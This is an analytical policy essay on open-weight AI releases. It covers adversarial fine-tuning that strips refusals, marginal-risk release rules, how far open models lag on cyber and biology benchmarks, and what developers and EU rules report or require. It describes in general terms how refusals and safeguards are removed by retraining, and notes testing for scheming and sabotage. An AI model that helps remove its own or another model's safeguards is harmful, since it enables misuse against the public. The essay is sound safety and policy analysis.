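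The case for filtering is even weaker in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give cyber attack and defence as their example. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker might also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws.

Scarce data would also hinder the attacker less. Hacking challenges are public, and a computer can check whether the model has solved one, so an attacker could train a filtered model by having it practice on them, without first collecting expert documents. OpenAI gained little from this kind of training with gpt-oss, but OpenAI had not filtered out that model's security knowledge, and a model with more to relearn might improve faster.

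In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so stronger refusals would not have helped. A useful safeguard would have to make the model refuse work that security professionals do every day, and keep refusing it after an attacker retrained the model.

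## Comparing a new model with those already released

If a model has a dangerous ability and its safeguards won't hold, the developer can still argue that publishing it changes little because people can already download something just as dangerous. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. It rests on marginal risk, which is the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

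The added risk of releasing a model is the expected harm if it is released minus the expected harm if it is not. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. The expected harm without the release includes harm from every other model and tool that people could use, now or later, so it changes over time. If another developer would publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, releasing one today adds roughly four months of misuse. The added risk can be negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

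### Two rules for deciding

A release standard could use one of two rules, limiting either the danger that each new model adds or the total danger from all public models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total is 80 today, the limit on the total is 100, and the first rule allows each release to add up to 4. If five developers each publish a model that adds 4, every release meets the first rule, but the total reaches 100. The first rule would also allow a sixth such model, which would take the total to 104, above the limit.

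If the total starts at D and each release adds the full allowance a, the total reaches the limit L after (L − D)/a releases. A stricter allowance only delays this. If the limit is 20 points above the starting total, cutting the allowance from 4 points to 1 means the total reaches the limit after twenty releases instead of five.

The rules can also disagree in the other direction, as these further invented cases show.

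| Total before | Total after | Small-addition rule | Fixed-limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83 | release | release |
| 80 | 90 | withhold | release |
| 98 | 101 | release | withhold |
| 105 | 105 | release | withhold |

In the second case, the fixed limit lets one developer use half of the remaining margin at once. In the last case, the total is already over the limit and the new model adds nothing to it, so withholding the model prevents no harm and loses whatever good it would have done.

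Wallace and colleagues warn of such a series of small steps and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, but they don't say what total would be too high. One possible fix is to compare every new model with those available on a fixed date. The fifth developer in the example would then have to report an addition of 20 instead of 4. But someone would still have to decide how much growth since that date is acceptable, which amounts to setting a fixed limit.

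### The comparison in OpenAI's study

OpenAI did not give the three rival open models the adversarial fine-tuning it gave gpt-oss or, in its own biology tests, a browser. The effect on the estimate of added risk is easiest to see in symbols. Let g be the score OpenAI got from gpt-oss and r the score it got from the best rival, and let G and R be the highest scores a skilled attacker could get from each. The error in the measured gap is:

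(g − r) − (G − R) = (R − r) − (G − g)

OpenAI worked much harder to draw out dangerous capabilities in gpt-oss than in the rival model, so it probably missed more in the rival. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, which is a safer error than understating it.

Wallace and colleagues similarly reply that they did not have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, and that most differences in the setup should favour gpt-oss. If another model still scores higher, they can be more confident that it is more capable. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much tools or training with a browser could improve an open model.

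The reply works as long as the question is how much gpt-oss added. Under a fixed limit, the same shortcut of testing rivals as published is risky because it understates how dangerous the public models already are. If the total of 80 in the example came from such tests, and fine-tuning the rivals would have shown it to be 90, half of the apparent margin would not exist. A developer or government applying a fixed limit would therefore have to fine-tune the leading public models too. Their weights are available, so the obstacle is mainly cost.

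OpenAI reports in the model card that it first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through its work. It says these two had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly move the state of the art. A newer model was the strongest rival on two of OpenAI's four main biology evaluations, and DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest on the other two. The new releases strengthened the argument for publishing gpt-oss without changing its dangerous abilities. Under a small-addition rule, a developer whose model fails the comparison may therefore be able to pass later with the same model, once others have released stronger ones.

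### The case for counting only the addition

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as search engines. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to identify a specific threat, then describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. After that, the analyst should present evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown how much risk open models added.

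A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what is already available. Withholding a model that explains how to culture a pathogen protects nobody if a textbook explains it equally well. The NTIA used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

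Withholding a model can also do harm. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its reverse engineering. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

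The letter's argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it before someone exploits it. Biology offers fewer such opportunities, because a model that helps someone grow a virus doesn't also give everyone else a vaccine.

### The least careful developer sets the baseline

Under the small-addition rule, if one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every competitor can then release an equally dangerous one and truthfully say that it adds little risk. Nobody can recall the first model, so the baseline does not go back down when the careless company improves its practices or goes out of business. The rule also lets a developer count its own earlier releases as part of the baseline, and so use several small steps to reach a level of risk that it could not have justified in one.

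A supporter of marginal risk can reply that the careless company has already done the damage, and that restraint by others would not undo it. This is a fair point if the two models are interchangeable, but often they are not. A new model with the same test scores may be cheaper, easier to fine-tune or able to run on more ordinary hardware. Judging models by marginal risk could also make the first reckless release more likely, because companies have less reason to object to a competitor's release if they know it will excuse their own.

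The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied when gpt-oss came out, covers cases in which another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

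These conditions are stricter than a plain small-addition rule, and they make some sense for closed models, where OpenAI could drop one layer of monitoring and keep the rest. They are hard to apply to open weights. If a competitor has published a High model and OpenAI wants to publish one too, versions of both without refusals will soon circulate, and it's difficult to see how OpenAI's could be more protective. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data might qualify, but if it worked, the model should score below High anyway. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it had judged the model below High.

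### How far behind open models are now

A comparison with other public models goes out of date quickly, at a rate that depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. That gap gives a rough idea of when today's leading abilities will be available to download. Estimates of the gap vary with the method. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its index of general capabilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, put it at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

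In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest were suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest typically require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It still matched them when AISI raised the limit to 50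 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The other test used cyber ranges. In one, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps completed, which reveals differences between models that OpenAI's ranges could not show because every model scored zero on them. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

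The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, in overall ability. That implies a lag of about four months in cybersecurity and six months overall.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points. GPT-5.5, released less than two months earlier, scored 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that those two closed models made in April.

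SaferAI, a non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, SaferAI placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. A closed model that refuses adds less to existing risk than its capability alone would suggest. If a developer ignores refusals when measuring closed models, as OpenAI did when it used o3 without refusals to represent what a determined attacker could extract, the baseline will be higher and the developer's own release will look more acceptable.

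Price also matters, but a comparison of success rates leaves it out. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model of similar skill on the short tasks. That 45-fold difference would matter to an attacker who expects to need hundreds of attempts.

Stronger open models have followed. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July and then published its weights. AISI and CAISI tested it together in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, while the leading US models produced them on 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes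 simulated network attack*. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as close to US models in cyber capability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai has since published those weights too and gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, less than half that of GLM-5.2.

The strongest public model therefore changed at least twice over the summer. A developer that began a comparison in June and finished it in September would have had to start again, and would probably have found the second comparison easier to pass.

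### Have open models reached High in cybersecurity?

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated the cybersecurity capability of every model they had evaluated as meaningfully below High, the level at which OpenAI begins to require stronger safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. GLM-5.2, an open model, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks, so it may already be at that level too.

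There are reasons to doubt this. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, so matching it does not prove that a model meets the definition of High. To meet it, a model must remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from expanding their operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. AISI's ranges resemble such attacks more closely than the short tasks do, and GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 on them. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found strong skills in areas such as reverse engineering and writing custom exploits, but the model did best on the short, bounded tasks.

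However, these results are minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve with the open models. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Neither institute trained GLM-5.2 further for hacking. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place during its capability tests, though removing them would probably have changed little, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI used to check them. In addition, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are stronger than the model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex.

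Open models have probably reached the level of cybersecurity capability at which OpenAI started to take precautions. No one has yet shown whether any of them meets OpenAI's full definition of High. Testing GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 with adversarial fine-tuning on realistic cyber ranges would be the most direct way to find out.

It is less clear how capable open models are in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. OpenAI has treated some of its own models as High in biology since July 2025, so if open models lag by as much as a year, they are now reaching that level. But this estimate is inferred from general ability, which is a poor guide to how much a model helps in a laboratory.

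If open models are already at High in cybersecurity, a developer could publish another model of the same strength under the small-addition rule by citing GLM-5.3. Under a fixed limit set at High, the developer would have to keep the weights private, although anyone could still download GLM-5.3. The limit would do more good for models that are much more capable than those already public, such as an open equivalent of Mythos Preview, because withholding one would still give defenders time to fix the flaws it could find.

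## What other developers reported before publishing weights

A developer that compares its model with those already public depends on what other developers have learned and chosen to publish. By October 2025, two months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, other developers had published very little about worst-case risk. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

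### A survey that stops in October 2025

The survey appeared in 2026 but uses download figures from 15 October 2025. Casper and colleagues picked the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and examined the most popular model from each. The ten models were gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite-3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and a small research model called LLaDA-8B.

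The survey recorded how much space each model's documents gave to five kinds of safeguard, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. No developer mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies afterwards. The survey also covered six image and video generators, chosen because people often use such models for deepfakes, and found no reports of tampering tests for them.

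The one-in-ten figure is only a rough guide to how developers of the most dangerous models behave, because the survey selected models by popularity. An elaborate search for worst-case capabilities in an 8-billion-parameter research model would probably waste money. But the sample also includes DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and OpenAI considered later versions of both strong enough to compare with gpt-oss. The sample omits Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 was the third model in OpenAI's comparison.

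### What a missing report can mean

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They offer three possible explanations for the gaps: developers rarely use these safeguards, use them without documenting it, or lack effective methods. The third explanation is hard to believe for the simplest form of the test, since a free tool can strip a model's refusals in minutes. It is more plausible for tests that train the model in a dangerous field, which require expert data and have no standard procedure.

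Developers also have little incentive to run the test, because an alarming result would force them to delay the release or explain why they went ahead. Outside researchers could do some of this testing, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

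In at least one case, the omission was deliberate. Before publishing the weights of Code World Model, a research model for programming, Meta tested its capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. It left malicious fine-tuning out of these tests because it assumed that malicious users would not be experts in developing language models. This is a weak assumption, since an amateur can download a version that an expert has already retrained. But Meta stated the assumption, so readers can judge it, which they can't do when a model card doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning.

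Several developers offer separate filters that screen requests and answers, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and Nvidia (NemoGuard). These filters help a business that wants to run a well-behaved chatbot. Casper and colleagues left them out of the survey because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter.

### Inkling's fine-tuning study

On 15 July 2026, the US company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, through internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations, and "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of study.

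For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. It then tested the variants on its evaluations for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reported that the variants gave attackers no additional help ("uplift") and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

This corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's test. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls the altered models "refusal-suppressed variants", which is more accurate than "worst-case". Thinking Machines describes no further training in biology or hacking. Such training, including practice at browsing, raised gpt-oss's scores by 2 to 9 points on OpenAI's four main biology evaluations, so developers can't assume that omitting it makes no difference.

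Thinking Machines published too few details of the study for readers to check it. It did not report scores for the altered models or name the dangerous-capability evaluations it used. It also did not disclose the training data, the amount of training, or the money and skill it assumed an attacker would have. It did not say which open models it compared Inkling with, or whether it removed their refusals too. If it left those refusals in place, the comparison would err on the cautious side, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI also withheld its training data and altered weights, but it published enough scores for METR and others to debate what they meant.

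The model card's only safety scores measure how the released version responds to harmful and harmless requests. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests. Its developer says refusals can't be treated as "a durable safeguard" for open weights, which makes these scores an odd choice of evidence.

Inkling's general performance does make the company's conclusion plausible. According to the model card, Inkling scored lower than GLM-5.2, which was already public, on several demanding tests. It scored 63.8% to GLM-5.2's 82.7% on a set of command-line tasks, and 54.3% to 62.1% on a set of software engineering problems. A model this far behind GLM-5.2 at programming is unlikely to be much better at hacking.

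General scores are less reassuring in biology. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would be of limited use in a laboratory because it could not process images, but Inkling can. Thinking Machines says it considered whether image and sound processing, customisation or ease of access could make harmful capabilities easier to use. It does not describe testing the altered models on laboratory images, which would have been the obvious way to check.

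### Inkling's outside testers and staged access

The four outside organisations with early access to Inkling each worked on a different area. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Only FAR.AI worked on weapons and cyberattacks, the fields that OpenAI's test covered.

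Thinking Machines reports that, compared with existing open models, the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk and, where safeguards were the concern, no meaningfully weaker safeguards. It does not say whether FAR.AI tested only the ordinary model or also the variants trained to comply, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines also proposes releasing models in stages. A company might first offer a model to a small group of users on its servers, then open it to the public under monitoring, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it. Between those stages, customers could fine-tune the model through a hosted service without holding the weights. The provider could monitor what they did and cut off their access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

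Hosted fine-tuning could show a developer what many different people try to do with a model, which its own test does not. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using the service this way would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. This conflicts somewhat with the plan to maintain guardrails during the same stage. An attacker could also wait for the weights to be released, so a trial period with no observed misuse would be weak evidence that nobody intends to misuse the model.

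Thinking Machines says it still has to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and what should stop a release, and it promises a more detailed version of the framework. It based its decision to release Inkling on whether doing so would add material risk beyond what open models already posed. The company expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

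### Meta's decisions on the Muse models

Meta started with a closed model, Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, explains why the company thought it could put the model into its assistant, Meta AI. Before safeguards, the model probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology under Meta's framework. Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would materially contribute to the threats the framework describes. After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower".

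Those safeguards were refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent malicious users, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. None of them would hold once the weights were public, so by Meta's own assessment, publishing that version would have meant releasing a model that was probably high risk.

Meta released a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates the release to 10 August and gives the model's size as 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models, hosts a copy of Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which says that the model was too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's framework but that Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

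Meta tested Muse Glimmer in chemistry and biology but inferred its ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control. Muse Spark had received "moderate or lower" in both, and Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Meta gave it the same ratings. The cybersecurity inference is reasonable for raw ability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking challenges on the first attempt, while Meta cites 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly the same set. But Meta also based Muse Spark's cyber rating partly on its refusals and on misuse monitoring, which don't support the same rating for a model running on someone else's computer.

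The model card does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. On the day of the release, Hugging Face reported that light fine-tuning would fit on a single high-end GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that retraining all the weights would take eight of them. Many of the people who downloaded the model could afford to make a version without refusals, and Meta could easily have paid to test one.

### A public model level with one rated high risk

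For the chemistry and biology rating, Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and included the much larger Kimi K3 for context. Comparing these scores with those Meta published for Muse Spark in April gives a result that Meta does not discuss. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Muse Spark (closed, April) | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4, 31B | Qwen3.6, 27B |
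|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods (MBCT) | 54.4 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 |

Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Spark on three of the six tests and lower on the other three. By Meta's own numbers, the public could already download a model with about as much hazardous scientific knowledge as Muse Spark, which Meta had judged probably high risk without safeguards. This comparison is more direct evidence about open models in biology than an estimate based on how many months they lag behind closed ones.

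The scores do not prove that Kimi K3 is high risk. Meta also based its rating of Muse Spark on tests of the practical bottlenecks that stop real attackers, and the Muse Glimmer card gives no bottleneck scores for Kimi K3. Meta ran the two sets of tests months apart and may have set them up differently. The ProtocolQA figures are far above the 28.2% that OpenAI reported for its fine-tuned gpt-oss, probably because Meta used a multiple-choice version instead of a short-answer one.

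However, the bottleneck tests in the April report also show that at least one open model performed close to Muse Spark before Meta published any Muse weights. Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models that it did not name. One matched Muse Spark at 92.0 on carrying out operations, scored 56.3 to Muse Spark's 50.0 on biological threats, and scored 53.3 to Muse Spark's 66.7 on chemical threats. The other two were well behind on all three measures.

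Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on every test, and Meta concluded that it was unlikely to materially enable new threats. However, the margin on ProtocolQA was only 1.7 points, and the compressed version of Muse Glimmer needs only 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people who could never run Kimi K3 at home can run Muse Glimmer. Meta's conclusion is still reasonable, since Gemma 4 is about the same size and did better on four of the six tests, but how much a release adds to existing threats also depends on how easily people can run the model.

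### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of a Muse model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model Meta assessed in April.

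According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights and run them on their own. Meta also says the model passed release criteria derived from its scaling framework.

It is unclear from Mint's report how Muse Spark 1.2 passed, given that the April version was probably high risk without safeguards. Meta might have made the new version less capable in chemistry and biology, for example by removing knowledge from it. It might have given the model credit for its refusals. Or, under its criteria, Meta might compare a model with what is already public, in which case Kimi K3 would have made the release much easier to justify.

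The answer determines how reassuring the pass is. If Meta removed the dangerous knowledge, the model should score low even after someone fine-tunes it. If the extra training mainly taught it to refuse, experience with other models suggests that versions without refusals will appear within days. If Meta relied on a comparison with other public models, its decision is weak evidence about the total danger. Meta could help show which explanation is right by publishing a score for Muse Spark Open with its refusals removed, using the same bottleneck tests as in April. Meta said it tested the original Muse Spark before and after applying protections, so it has some experience with this kind of comparison.

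Meta is still withholding its most advanced system, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The policy could give Meta time to see how people misuse a closed model before it publishes a similar one, but it does not show that Meta's next most advanced model is safe to publish.

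Muse Spark Open is also fairly easy to run for its size. According to Mint, two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors. A version of Muse Spark Open retrained by someone else would run on the same two desktops.

### Where reporting stands

The table shows which tests developers have reported. "Not mentioned" means the documents contain nothing about the test, and "left out" means the developer said it had not done the test.

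| Model | Released version | Refusals removed | Further training in dangerous skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | refusals and capabilities, with scores | yes, with scores | yes, with scores |
| Inkling | refusals, with scores; capabilities, without scores | yes, without scores | not mentioned |
| Muse Glimmer | chemistry and biology, with scores; cyber rating inferred | not mentioned | not mentioned |
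| Code World Model | capabilities | left out | left out |
| Muse Spark Open | passed Meta's release criteria | unclear | unclear |
| Nine other models in the 2025 survey | not part of the survey | not mentioned | not mentioned |

OpenAI is the only developer in the table that reports the whole test, and Thinking Machines reports about half of it. The other nine models in the survey came from developers that have since released stronger ones or may do so. Z.ai went from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek from R1 to V4. The lack of a reported test for an older model doesn't show how the company tested its successor, so the survey can't show whether Chinese developers changed their practice in 2026. It also can't show how Google tested Gemma 4 or how Nvidia tested Nemotron 3 Ultra. The survey did not include Moonshot or the French company Mistral, which recently released the trillion-parameter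 Large 4.

Competitors have measured how some of these newer models behave as released. The Thinking Machines model card includes scores on FORTRESS, a test that uses adversarial prompts to try to get harmful answers, where higher scores are better. Inkling scored 78.0%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 77.6%, GLM-5.2 71.3%, Kimi K2.6 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. On the easier StrongREJECT, all of them scored between 98.5% and 99.8%, so a developer that reported only that test could make any of these models look equally safe.

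Based on their FORTRESS scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro will probably need stronger filters than Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is useful for a company choosing a model for its customers to know. The scores are of little use in deciding whether either developer should have published its weights, because they mostly measure refusals that an attacker can remove.

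## What laws and government testing programmes require

Few governments require developers to test what their open models could do after an attacker has modified them. The European Union comes closest. Its code of practice lists fine-tuning as one way to test a model but lets the developer choose which attackers to consider. The United States reviews some advanced models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the review does not cover open models.

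### Which open models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and their risks could spread widely across the EU market. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

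Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the EU AI Act. A developer that uses a free and open-source licence can skip some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act also applies to foreign companies that place models on the EU market, and its recitals count direct download as one way of doing so. A Chinese developer that publishes weights worldwide can therefore have the same duties as a European one.

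The threshold measures the computing power used in training, which is only loosely related to danger. A common estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by this estimate it would pass the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would add more operations.

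gpt-oss probably fell short of the threshold. If all 2.1 million GPU-hours of its training had run at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the chip's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴, and real training runs are usually well below top speed. The one open model with a full published test may therefore not have been among those the Act presumes to be risky. A model below the line can still have systemic risk if it is capable enough.

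The threshold may also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and also consider measures of capability.

### What the Code asks testers to do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet their duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by other means. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral had committed to it.

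The part of the Code on systemic risk, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has an appendix on elicitation that comes close to describing OpenAI's test. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing power, to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

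This is a strong argument for adversarial fine-tuning tests of an open-weight model, since people who want to misuse the model can retrain its weights. The Code's definition of "model" also includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't assess only the version that refuses harmful requests.

But fine-tuning is still only an example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reporting with the Code, also treats it as one. A developer could argue that it had drawn out the same abilities by other means. For gpt-oss, removing the refusals would probably have been hard to avoid, but the further biology training would have been easier to leave out.

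The Code also lets developers write their own risk scenarios. If those scenarios include only amateur misusers, as Meta assumed for Code World Model, the duty to match misusers' abilities in testing is much easier to meet.

The Code is more specific about the theft of model weights. Developers must protect unreleased weights against several kinds of attacker, including an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It gives no such figures for a group that downloads published weights and retrains them, so OpenAI had to choose its own seven-figure budget, and another developer could choose a few hundred dollars.

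The Code's rules on safeguards also mention fine-tuning. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. The more a release decision depends on safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer must test them. A developer that relies on refusals to safeguard an open-weight model would find the robustness requirement hard to meet, given the TamperBench results. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first as a safeguard.

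Developers must also leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and people getting around safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so it leaves open whether a model like gpt-oss, which scored 10.7 points below the expert threshold on one troubleshooting test, would be far enough below it.

### Which models can serve as a baseline

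The Code reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on capability benchmarks, apart from small differences that add no material risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is materially more dangerous. The developer then does not have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report.

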